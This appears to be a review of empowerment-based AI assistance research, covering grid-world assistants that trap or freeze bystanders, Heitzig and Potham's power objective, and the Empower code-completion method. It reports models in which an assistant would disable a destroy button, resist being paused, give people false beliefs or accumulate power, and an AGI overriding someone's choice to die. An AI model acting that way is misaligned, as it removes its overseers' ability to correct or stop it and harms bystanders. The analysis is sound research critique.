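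On changing people's values, Cannell argued that a superhuman AGI could make someone richer far more efficiently by doing the work itself than by turning them into a better earner. He added that empowering a person only makes sense if they remain the same person, so the AGI would have to preserve their identity. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, replied that the AGI would treat identity as a constraint, looking for the most powerful future being that still counted as the original person. It would have no reason to preserve anything that its definition of identity left out. He compared people's values to rivers that all flow into the same ocean, where you can't tell which river the water came from.

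Whether the AGI has a reason to change what people want depends on how it adds up their power over time. If it counts their power on only one date, and they can't spend any before then, their wishes don't affect the score. If it counts their power repeatedly, someone who intends to spend it will lower the score later, and the AGI could prevent this by changing that intention. The second version is closer to existing methods such as ESR, which adds up empowerment over the whole interaction.

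The disagreement was sharpest over death, which ends a person's empowerment. A commenter called JenniferRM imagined someone who calmly decides to die after centuries of good life, and predicted that the AGI would not allow it. Cannell agreed but thought any well-aligned AGI would do the same. His example was a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a small brain injury and who, before the injury, would have wanted others to intervene. He also argued that most suicidal people would choose relief from their suffering over death if they could have it. This argument is strong for illness and treatable distress, but JenniferRM's example involved neither. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia.

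A commenter objected to the formula itself, arguing that an AGI could maximise channel capacity by forcing a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their keystrokes and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every keystroke would have enormous consequences, but the person couldn't deliberately choose any of those consequences. The hallway with swapped signs is a small version of this problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later proved more generally that rearranging which outcome follows from which goal leaves the information measures unchanged, even if the person can no longer attain any of their goals.

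Cannell had noticed a related flaw. Some sequence of characters you could type now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so measured by channel capacity, the money is almost as accessible as your savings. He suggested counting only actions that people could realistically work out. This would exclude the cryptocurrency but not the box, because its occupant can easily press any key. To exclude the box as well, the AGI would have to count only the outcomes a person could bring about on purpose, and to model what they know and how they would pursue each outcome.

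## What happens to people the assistant does not serve?

The objectives described so far score one person's situation, but a robot that helps a nurse also moves among patients and other staff. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studies what happens to a bystander when an assistant learns to empower someone else. It cites Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots. In his experience, a device won't get regular use unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

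### A box in the hallway

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds that each contain a person, a bystander and an assistant. Both people are simulated and follow a fixed route-planning program. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and they can share that square, so one person's success doesn't rule out the other's. On the way, they can't walk through each other. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it doesn't know either person's goal.

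In one layout, the person starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The trained assistant pushed a box across the hallway and shut the bystander in. The person would have done just as well if the assistant had moved aside. The assistant never pulled the box back, because nothing in its reward depended on the bystander.

Each assistant had one of four objectives: an estimate of the person's empowerment, the variance proxy from Du and colleagues, discrete choice or entropic choice. Each also had one of four sets of abilities, and each set was tested in its own hand-designed layout. Some assistants could push and pull neighbouring blocks, some could only push, some could move any block without being in the grid, and some could also freeze the bystander for four steps. The bystander was significantly worse off under every objective in every layout. Assistants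 that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on, although nothing rewarded freezing directly. A likely reason is that a bystander who walks around sometimes gets in the person's way, which weakens the link between the person's actions and where the person ends up.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the keys and goals. The assistant trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. In the revised version of the study, they also generated whole layouts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

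These percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in a home, because the program that generates the layouts looks for a starting place where boxes can trap the person, gives the bystander a goal within reach, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's route. The person therefore has a lot to gain and the bystander has something to lose. Yang and colleagues say the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one of them can pass through at a time.

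The revised version defines the harm by comparison with a reference assistant. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's expected total empowerment when the assistant follows policy π. An assistant with policy π_A disempowers the bystander if

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0.$$

Whether a bystander counts as disempowered depends on the baseline, as with the side-effect penalties of Krakovna and colleagues. The experiments compared trained assistants with one that acted at random. A random assistant will sometimes block a hallway by accident, so a bystander could be worse off with a trained assistant than with none and still not count as disempowered.

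A theorem gives a condition for this harm. An action is a trade-off if, compared with some alternative, it raises the person's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. If the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs than the reference assistant, and everything else it does differently benefits the bystander by at most ε, then D_B is at least ηδ_B − ε. For example, three extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits lower it by 0.6 bits in total, so if the other benefits are at most 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits. The theorem assumes that the assistant keeps making trade-offs and that nothing makes up for them, and only the experiments show that this happens.

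The theorem does help explain why a more capable assistant isn't always worse for bystanders. A new ability may give the assistant a new way to harm them, as freezing did, or it may let the assistant help the person without a trade-off. For example, an assistant that can pull boxes as well as push them can undo its own obstructions. Removing abilities doesn't reliably protect bystanders. The assistant that could only push harmed the bystander about as much as the one that could also pull, and it helped the person less.

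The empowerment estimate in these experiments is cruder than the definition. It measures how much a person's next action reveals about their position some steps later, when everyone, including the assistant, moves at random in between. Random steps soon hide the effect of the first one. On a line where each step goes left or right, the first step carries 1 bit about the position after one step, 0.5 bits after two and 0.31 bits after three. Someone who chose all three steps could pick any of four final positions, which is 2 bits. The estimate can also be too high, although the 2025 version calls it a lower bound on effective empowerment. A person who always goes to the kitchen has zero effective empowerment, but the estimate treats them as someone who might go anywhere. The main finding doesn't depend on the estimate, because the bystander's reward fell too.

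One remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. This worked better than Yang and colleagues expected. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the assisted person's fell significantly. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is fair. They also note that the assistant would need to know what every bystander is able to do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

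### Scoring everyone's chances

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective that counts everyone in the assistant's model of the world, so there are no bystanders. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), they derived most of the objective's formulas from axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet.

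They start with the chance, described earlier, that person h would attain goal g from state s if they tried. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen. The chance is 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise

$$C_h(s,g) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h(s',g)\big],$$

where s′ is the next state and γ_h discounts for delay. If the world model comes to an end before the person attains the goal, the chance is zero. The axioms allow other formulas too, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

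Three of the axioms do most of the work in fixing the formula for individual power, I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ:

- Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives a person more power. This is why each chance is raised to a fixed exponent.
- Power must add up across unrelated situations, which leads to the logarithm.
- Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ to be greater than 1.

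With ζ = 2, a person who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power, while a person who can bring about any one of four outcomes with a probability of one half has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over k outcomes scores log₂ k, and a random draw among them that the person can't influence scores −log₂ k.

This preference for reliability works against people who badly want something difficult. Raising a chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum, while raising one from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. The assistant would get almost six times as much credit for making an easy errand more likely to succeed as for doubling a patient's chance of recovery.

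### Adding up power across people

The next formula combines everyone's power at a given moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI), where I is their power in bits. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits and halves with each additional bit. The axioms behind this formula require that the result not depend on who has which amount of power, that adding a person with unlimited power change nothing, and that moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one count as an improvement, as long as the second person doesn't end up with more power than the first.

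Suppose a person is shut in by a box and can attain only one goal, while a bystander can attain eight. The assistant can leave the box where it is, push it into the hallway, or give both people some room by moving it partway.

| What the assistant does | Person's power | Bystander's power | Sum | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
| Pushes it into the hallway | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |
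| Moves it partway | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 | 0.42 |

An assistant that serves only the person and one that maximises the sum would both push the box into the hallway. P is highest when the assistant moves the box partway. P can't rise above zero while the bystander has 0 bits, however powerful the person becomes.

Heitzig and Potham prove that this protects a person's last two-way choice. With ξ = 1, a gain to one other person who already has 1 bit never justifies taking someone from 1 bit to 0. But gains to two others can justify it, if both rise from 1 bit to 3. The protection holds against gains to k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, so protecting against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. People with many options get weaker protection. With ξ = 1, if someone loses one of a large number of options, giving two more to an equally powerful person makes up for it, as does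 giving five more to someone with twice as many options.

P also doesn't depend on who loses power. If the assistant couldn't move the box partway, it would push it into the hallway, because −0.09 is better than −0.17. Compared with leaving the box alone, this would disempower the bystander in the sense used by Yang and colleagues. P would still improve slightly, because one person has 0 bits either way and the other has 4 bits instead of 3.

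### Adding up power over time

The long-term measure adds up penalties over time and then averages over possible futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here γ_r is the assistant's own discount factor, η sets how much it dislikes uneven power over time, and ρ sets how much it dislikes uncertainty. Suppose there are two moments, no discounting, and η and ρ are both 1. A steady P of 1 then gives an L of 0, while a P of 3 followed by −1 gives an L of −1.09, although the average P is the same. The axioms also allow a plain discounted sum or a formula that favours unevenness. Heitzig and Potham chose this version because they want the assistant to avoid periods of low power.

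Every moment adds a penalty, even when everyone is powerful, so a world that ends soon scores better than one that goes on, unless the model adds penalties for the time after the end. Each additional person also lowers P, so P would rise if someone died and dropped out of the sum. A designer would have to keep the dead in the sum at 0 bits to prevent this. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in large applications, as they do in welfare economics.

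The assistant then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action. Under this rule, called soft maximisation, the assistant is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. In the box example, if only the immediate result counts and β_r is 5, the assistant moves the box partway about 77% of the time and pushes it into the hallway about 13% of the time.

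In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig (2025) explained that full maximisation would guarantee that the assistant doesn't disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. Soft maximisation is a precaution in case either is wrong, but it means the assistant will sometimes choose an action that its measure correctly rates as worse.

The 2026 paper also suggests using the measure as a limit on an assistant that serves a particular person. The assistant could work out what that person wants, then help in any way whose expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping everyone's combined power at its present level forever. This is closer to what people usually expect of an assistant, and it might avoid some of the loss of help that Yang and colleagues saw when they added up empowerment. But because the limit applies to the total,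 the assistant could still push the box into the hallway.

### How the measure compares with channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove a link between individual power and empowerment in its original sense. Their proof covers a single choice in which each possible result is a separate goal and the person always picks the best action for the goal they have. With ζ = 1, individual power is then at least as large as empowerment. For example, a two-way choice that works 90% of the time gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits of power, and 0.53 bits of empowerment. For larger values of ζ, individual power is at least

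$$\max_{\pi_h}\big[I(a;s') - (\zeta-1)\,H(s'|a)\big],$$

which subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. With ζ = 2, the same choice gives 0.70 bits of power, and the formula gives 0.06.

In this narrow case, an assistant that increases empowerment also raises the minimum for what people can attain. But the result doesn't hold if people make mistakes. With ζ = 1, the person in the hallway without signs has zero power, despite having 2 bits of empowerment. The result also depends on every outcome being a goal, so it doesn't cover the ten switches and their coloured lights.

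### Orders, pauses and irreversible steps

Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They derive some of these predictions in small models and argue for others informally.

The assistant would follow orders because it benefits from making commitments. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and the assistant doesn't know which. If it did A straight away, A would have a chance of 1 and B a chance of 0, so with ζ = 2 the sum inside the logarithm would be 1. If it offered two unlabelled buttons, the person could only guess, and the sum would be ½. If it labelled the buttons and committed to obeying them, the sum could be as high as 2. The 2026 paper proves more generally that, with one perfectly rational person, the assistant never does worse by its own measure if it commits in advance to the policy it would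 have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it.

The same calculation leads the assistant to take decisions away from unreliable people. If the person presses the right button with probability p, the labelled buttons give a sum of 2p², which is more than 1 only if p is above about 71%. The assistant would choose a task itself for anyone it expects to do worse than that.

The assistant would ask for confirmation because people make mistakes. In one model, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the discount factor γ_h is 0.99, and the process starts again if their answers don't match. Obeying at once gives each task a discounted chance of success of 0.89. Asking once raises this to 0.96, and asking twice gives slightly less. Heitzig and Potham predicted in 2025 that the assistant would ask twice, because their formula left out the delay in the round that succeeds.

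In this model, the assistant cares only about the present, so the model doesn't show that the assistant would avoid irreversible steps. The argument that it would is informal. An irreversible step may reduce people's options at every later moment, and L includes all of those moments, so an assistant that cares about the future has a reason to wait.

The assistant would also limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a person picks the right option with probability proportional to e^β and each wrong one with probability proportional to 1. The best number of options is then (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, six options give 1.09 bits of power and twenty give 0.65, even though the person's empowerment rises from 2.6 to 4.3 bits. This result assumes that each extra option causes the same amount of confusion. A person with a good search function might have no trouble with twenty.

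The prediction about correction is less certain. In the model, the assistant can disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds one bit to the power the person has from other sources, which depends on whether the assistant is running. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will usually disable the destroy button, because destruction is permanent, but will leave the pause button working unless the person would use it too often or relies too heavily on the assistant.

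However, their proof uses y^(−ξη) as the penalty for having y bits, while their own formula gives 2^(−ξηy). With the correct penalty, and with ξ and η both 1, leaving only the pause button working is better than disabling both buttons if

$$\gamma_r\,p\,(2^{\,y-x}-1) < 1,$$

where p is the probability that the person has the assistant paused at any given step. With γ_r at 0.99, an assistant that adds 3 bits to the person's power would accept being paused up to about 14% of the time. One that adds 10 bits would accept it only about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 9% in the published example. The more people gain from the assistant, the stronger its reason to prevent them from pausing it.

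Other predictions rest on informal arguments. Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, to divide resources fairly evenly, and to withhold dangerous tools from people likely to misuse them. They also think the assistant might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would lead them to coordinate badly. It might also gain more power than it gives to people, for example by doing research only it can understand. The measure doesn't count the assistant's own power, so the assistant has no direct reason to avoid this.

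The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a grid world with a single simulated person behind a locked door. The assistant counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a program can learn from the measure in a very small world. Because the experiment had only one person, it couldn't test how the measure balances people against each other. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on larger-scale methods and experiments, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

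### The list of goals and the model of people

How a designer divides up the list of possible goals affects whom the assistant protects. Suppose two people can each go to the kitchen or the garden, but the list divides the garden into eight activities for one of them. That person scores log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, and the other scores 1 bit. With ξ = 1, losing one bit adds 0.11 to the first person's penalty and 0.5 to the second's. The assistant would treat the same proportional loss as 4.5 times as serious for the second person, only because the list describes their options in less detail.

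Heitzig and Potham recognise that errors and manipulation could distort the list. They suggest one alternative, which is to treat every possible continuation of the present state as a goal. The assistant would then need no separate list, but the result would depend on how finely the world model divides up the world. All 1,024 patterns of light would count as goals if the model represented them as separate states.

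Mistakes in the model of how people pursue their goals matter too. If the assistant wrongly predicts that a bystander would never find a side door, it calculates that the bystander has no chance of reaching the rooms behind it, so locking the door doesn't lower the value of the assistant's objective. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose part of this model for the incentives it creates rather than for its realism. They assume that people expect the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out, which gives the assistant a reason to make commitments.

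Goal inference relies on the same kind of model and a starting belief about the person's goals. Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring goals because goals change and behaviour is often ambiguous. But they suggest a compromise in which the assistant gives more weight to goals that seem more likely given a person's behaviour. How quickly it updates those weights would determine how it balances acting on what the person seems to want against keeping other goals within reach.

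## How has a language model been trained to empower its user?

The assistants described so far worked in grids, games and simulated kitchens, where a program can list the possible actions and record the states they lead to. Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code. They released their method, Empower, in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Du and colleagues had already tested an empowerment-based assistant with people, but in a video game. Ellis and colleagues say their results are the first from a real setting, as far as they know.

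The setting resembles GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code at the programmer's cursor. The person writes part of a program, and the assistant suggests what comes next. The person accepts or rejects the suggestion, writes more, and continues this way until they decide they have finished. The state is the text so far, and the person's action is the text they add. Ellis and colleagues argue that current training methods push assistants to complete tasks on their own, which in code produces long suggestions full of guesses about what the person intends.

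### Choosing where to stop

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. Empower uses these probabilities to cut training examples out of existing programs. It takes a program, picks a point in it, and treats everything before that point as what the person has already written. A language model then scores the text that really came next, and Empower keeps the longest stretch whose total surprise is below a threshold η:

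$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat{p}(x_{n+1:n+i}\mid x_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}.$$

Here x_{1:n} is the text so far, i is the number of tokens kept, and p̂ is the probability that the scoring model gives them. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the rule keeps text as long as the cumulative probability exceeds 2^(−η).

With η = 0.32, the cumulative probability must exceed about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60. The first three multiply to 0.94, so Empower keeps them. The fourth would bring the product down to 0.56, so the example ends before it. In a program, the first three tokens might begin a loop, and the fourth might set how many times it runs. The assistant learns to write the beginning and leave the number to the person.

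The threshold applies to the whole stretch, so the assistant can also stop in the middle of routine text, not just at decisions. With a threshold of 0.32, an example whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 ends after 22 tokens, even if the next token is just as routine.

Ellis and colleagues then fine-tuned the assistant on these examples, continuing its training on new text. The method uses no reward, ratings or simulator, and the only training signal is where each example ends. The scoring model was the assistant's own model before fine-tuning, and it was given only the code written so far, without the programming problem. A step that the problem requires but that can't be inferred from the earlier code therefore counts as unpredictable, and the assistant leaves it to the person.

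The training data consisted of programs written for 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The conference abstract describes the method as needing only examples of human-written text, but in the experiments Google's language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote one solution to each problem. The researchers kept the solutions whether or not they worked.

### From predictable text to empowerment

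The argument for the method starts with boilerplate, the standard code that most programs of a certain kind contain. Boilerplate is easy to predict, so a person's keystrokes while typing it carry little information about the future. If the assistant types it instead, the person can focus on choices that carry more information.

Ellis and colleagues make the argument formal with the inequality that also limits the effective empowerment of people who have made up their minds. Let a be the next thing the person types and x⁺ the later text. Then

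$$I(a;x^+\mid x_{1:n}) \le H(a\mid x_{1:n}) \approx -\log_2\hat{p}(a\mid x_{1:n}).$$

The last step replaces the entropy of everything the person might type with the surprise of what they did type.

A person's influence can't exceed the entropy of their choices, and this inequality justifies completing predictable text. But it doesn't show that the person has much influence where the assistant stops. For example, if a programmer is equally likely to name a counter i or k, the choice has one bit of entropy, but the program does the same thing either way.

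Whether the name counts as influence depends on what the later state records. If it records the text and nobody deletes anything, the later text always contains the name, so effective empowerment equals the entropy. By this measure, a person typing random letters has a lot of influence. If the state records what the program does, the name has no influence, but you can't tell this from the scoring model's probabilities.

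Predictable choices can also matter a great deal. Suppose that, at some point in a program, 98% of programmers would write "greater than" and 2% would write "greater than or equal to". The choice has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so Empower would normally let the assistant make it, even though it may determine whether the program works. The exact effective empowerment would be just as low, so the problem comes from the measure itself, which also gives a score of zero to someone who always goes to the kitchen.

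The approximation also adds an error. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.85 and thirty others share the remaining 0.15 equally. The entropy is 1.35 bits, but the surprise of the most likely token is only 0.23 bits, so with η = 0.32, Empower would keep that token whenever the programmer wrote it. Over many programs, the average surprise would be at least as large as the entropy. But Empower applies the threshold to one program at a time, so it selects the cases in which the programmer wrote the expected token.

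Empower also measures the person's influence only one action ahead. Ellis and colleagues took the measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* but set the discount factor γ to 0. This makes the later state the next one and leaves a single term in the sum, so the assistant has no reason to prepare for influence the person will gain later. The 2024 theorem about reward concerns discount factors close to 1, so even a corrected version wouldn't apply to Empower.

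The method doesn't measure how much influence the person has after accepting a suggestion. If an example ended because twenty-two routine tokens had together reached the threshold, the person's next token would probably be routine too. An example could also end just before a spelling mistake, which is hard to predict. Empower trains an assistant to write what the person would have written anyway. This plausibly leaves people with more influence, but the derivation doesn't establish that it does.

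### Results with a simulated programmer

The first experiment used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competition problems. Gemma played the person. It saw the problem, judged each suggestion, and then added up to 10 tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. The assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, and of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, from Alibaba. They were instructed to infer from the code what the person wanted.

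Ellis and colleagues compared Empower, with η = 0.32, with other assistants. "Base" is the original model, and "Base-10" is the same model with its suggestions cut off after 10 tokens. "SFT-10" and "SFT-20" were fine-tuned on the same solutions as Empower, but always on the next 10 or 20 tokens. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test, with standard errors between 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

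| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| SFT-20 | 7.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| SFT-10 | 6.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Base-10 | 6.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Base | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Empower raised the pass rate by at least two-thirds in every comparison and more than doubled it in several. In a repeat of the experiment with a larger Llama model as the person, Empower again had the highest pass rate with all three assistants. Its smallest lead was with Qwen3-8B, at 21.8% to Base-10's 19.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

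In the abstract of the 2025 version, the average gain over a fine-tuned baseline is 192%. The gain over SFT-20 ranged from 31% to 191% across the six pairings of assistant and simulated person, so 192% is close to the largest gain and well above the average. The figure does not appear in the conference abstract.

Ellis and colleagues also wanted to account for effort, so they introduced the discounted pass rate. A program that fails scores zero, and one that passes scores

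$$0.999^{\,0.1\,\times\,\text{tokens read}\;+\;0.5\,\times\,\text{tokens written}}.$$

A person who writes a correct 300-token program alone scores 0.86. If they instead write 100 tokens and read 400 tokens of suggestions, they score 0.91. The score is weighted on the assumption that writing a token takes five times as much effort as checking one.

Empower also had the best discounted pass rates, mainly because it led to more correct programs. Dividing the discounted pass rate by the ordinary one gives the average score of the programs that passed. With Gemma as the simulated person, that average was 0.85 to 0.88 for Empower and 0.86 to 0.90 for Base, so the person spent no less effort per correct program with Empower. The additional problems solved with Empower may have been harder, though.

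The experiment also showed that acceptance is a poor guide to helpfulness. When the larger Llama model stood in for the person, it accepted 54% to 60% of Base-10's suggestions and 32% to 49% of Empower's, but pass rates were lower with Base-10. Ellis and colleagues suggest that people accept short suggestions more readily, whether or not they are right.

Two features of the simulation favoured a cautious assistant. The simulated programmer couldn't change earlier code, so one accepted mistake could ruin the program, whereas real programmers can delete what they don't want. The same model wrote the training solutions and simulated the programmer, so the fine-tuned assistants were trained on thousands of programs written by the model they were helping.

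The published results don't include the simulated person working alone, so it is unclear how much Empower improved the person's programs and how much it did less damage than the other assistants. Someone who rejects every suggestion is almost working alone, except that 50 rounds of typing limit them to 500 tokens.

### Eighteen programmers

In the second experiment, 18 people each worked on a Python program to simulate either a player walking on a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants first had up to 25 minutes to attempt the problem alone. They then started again with one assistant for up to 15 minutes, and once more with the other. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

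Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was the Empower version, and the other, Base-20, was the original model with its suggestions cut off after 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no real preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5% of the time (one-sided p = 0.015). Including equally strong results in the other direction doubles this to about 3.1% (two-sided p = 0.031). With so few participants, the true share who would prefer Empower could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%.

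Eleven participants rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Seventeen said that they had to delete its work less often. The editor's records show how differently the two assistants behaved:

| | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
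| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was about two percentage points higher with Empower, a relative increase of 31%. The reported p-value of 0.0002 matches a test that treats all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But the suggestions were shown to only 18 people, who probably differed in how readily they accept them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

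Both rates are low. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the suggestions they see in editors made by the software company JetBrains. The comparison is rough, since the tools, models and tasks differ, but it suggests that neither assistant was close to a good commercial one.

Base-20's suggestions were nearly twice as long as Empower's, which may explain much of the preference, since longer suggestions take more time to read and have more room for mistakes. Length also affects how to interpret the deletions. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people later deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from Base-20.

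The same figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from Base-20. If those suggestions were of average length, they totaled roughly 730 characters from Empower and 1,690 from Base-20. People probably accept shorter suggestions more often, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, the study doesn't show that Empower supplied more of the text, and it reports no comparison of how many people solved the problem or how quickly.

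The study also used a different threshold from the simulation, η = 4, which Ellis and colleagues chose because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. At this threshold, the cumulative probability has to exceed only 1/16, or about 6%, so the example with the loop would no longer end before the token with a probability of 0.60. Empower could keep five such tokens in a row, or three choices each as uncertain as a coin toss. The simulated version therefore fits Ellis and colleagues' description of an assistant that completes the obvious and no more better than the version people used does.

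Empower needs no human ratings to prepare its examples, but the choice of the threshold η still depended on people's preferences, because the theory doesn't determine its value. Du and colleagues similarly had to tune the weight on their empowerment term, which they did by counting successful landings.

Finally, participants had already worked on the problem alone before they met either assistant, so most of them presumably knew what they wanted to write. That suits an assistant that finishes a line the person already has in mind. The study provides little evidence about how well it would help someone who is stuck or still choosing an approach. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real-world code often differs from competition problems in style and difficulty. They expect the method to be useful for other kinds of writing, but they tested it only on competition-style programming.

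### How much of the result is knowing when to stop?

In the simulation, Empower, SFT-10 and SFT-20 learned from the same solutions and differed only in where each training example ended. Empower's advantage over the other two therefore came entirely from its choice of stopping points. Whether empowerment explains why those stopping points are good is still an open question.

Companies that sell coding tools have achieved similar results without it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor learned when to stay silent from users' approval. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 if the person accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

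$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The rise in acceptance is close to the 31% in the study of 18 programmers, although Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than Base-20, a larger reduction than Cursor's.

Hiding suggestions that a programmer seems unlikely to accept can have an even larger effect. De Moor and colleagues tested a filter that does this in three programming languages, and acceptance rose by 33% to 48%. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, but these declines were not statistically significant. A filter can't improve any individual suggestion, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that an assistant has become better at writing code.

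Acceptance can also be a misleading training target. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used data from 535 programmers to show, in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, that rewarding a system for acceptance can lower the quality of its suggestions. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts how much accepted text stays in the final code.

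Empower learns from fixed text rather than people's reactions, so an assistant can't raise its score by producing suggestions that merely look good. An early version of GitHub's model, which was trained on rewards, filled its code with unnecessary comments because it had learned to favour longer completions. Empower also needs far less data. Ellis and colleagues used a few thousand solutions, while Cursor's model learns from users' responses to more than 400 million requests a day.

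A rule very similar to Empower's follows from the aim of saving people work. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, trained models to leave a marked blank where they are unsure, and to continue with the code after it. Let C_blank be the cost to the person of filling a blank and C_wrong the cost of finding and correcting a wrong guess. A guess that is right with probability P has an expected cost of C_wrong(1 − P), so a blank is cheaper when

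$$P < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{blank}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If correcting a mistake takes five times as much effort as filling a blank, the model should guess only when it is at least 80% sure. This matches Empower's threshold of 0.32 if we treat the whole stretch as one guess. The threshold of 4 would make sense only if correcting a mistake took about 7% more effort than filling a blank. This derivation doesn't use the idea of influence over the future, and it ties the threshold to the relative effort of the two tasks, which a designer could check by measuring how people work.

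Zhu and colleagues at Tencent tested their model on a far larger scale than Ellis and colleagues. In 1.8 million interactions with real users, it reduced cursor movements and edits by 37% and reading and editing time by 31%, compared with a model that always wrote complete code. Its suggestions were slightly longer (12.5 tokens against 11.1), so the improvement didn't come from writing less. These results are better evidence than Empower's that stopping at uncertain points helps people, but they don't specifically support the empowerment explanation.

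When Zhu and colleagues had untrained models replace every token above a fixed level of uncertainty with a blank, the badly placed blanks cancelled out the benefit of the good ones. Models they trained on records of users' changes did much better. This result doesn't apply directly to Empower, which uses its fixed threshold only to prepare examples, because the assistant may learn something subtler from them. But it suggests that people's edits contain information about good stopping points that a model's own probabilities lack.

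Other evidence is mixed on whether unpredictable tokens mark real decisions. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDec*, compared a model's failed programs with correct solutions and found 46 points where the logic went wrong. The median entropy at these points was 1.26, compared with 0.03 at the other 2,889 tokens, so logic errors tend to occur where the model is unsure. But a quarter of the other tokens, more than 700, had an entropy above 0.34. Most of the moderately uncertain tokens were not places where the program went wrong, though some may have been decisions the model got right.

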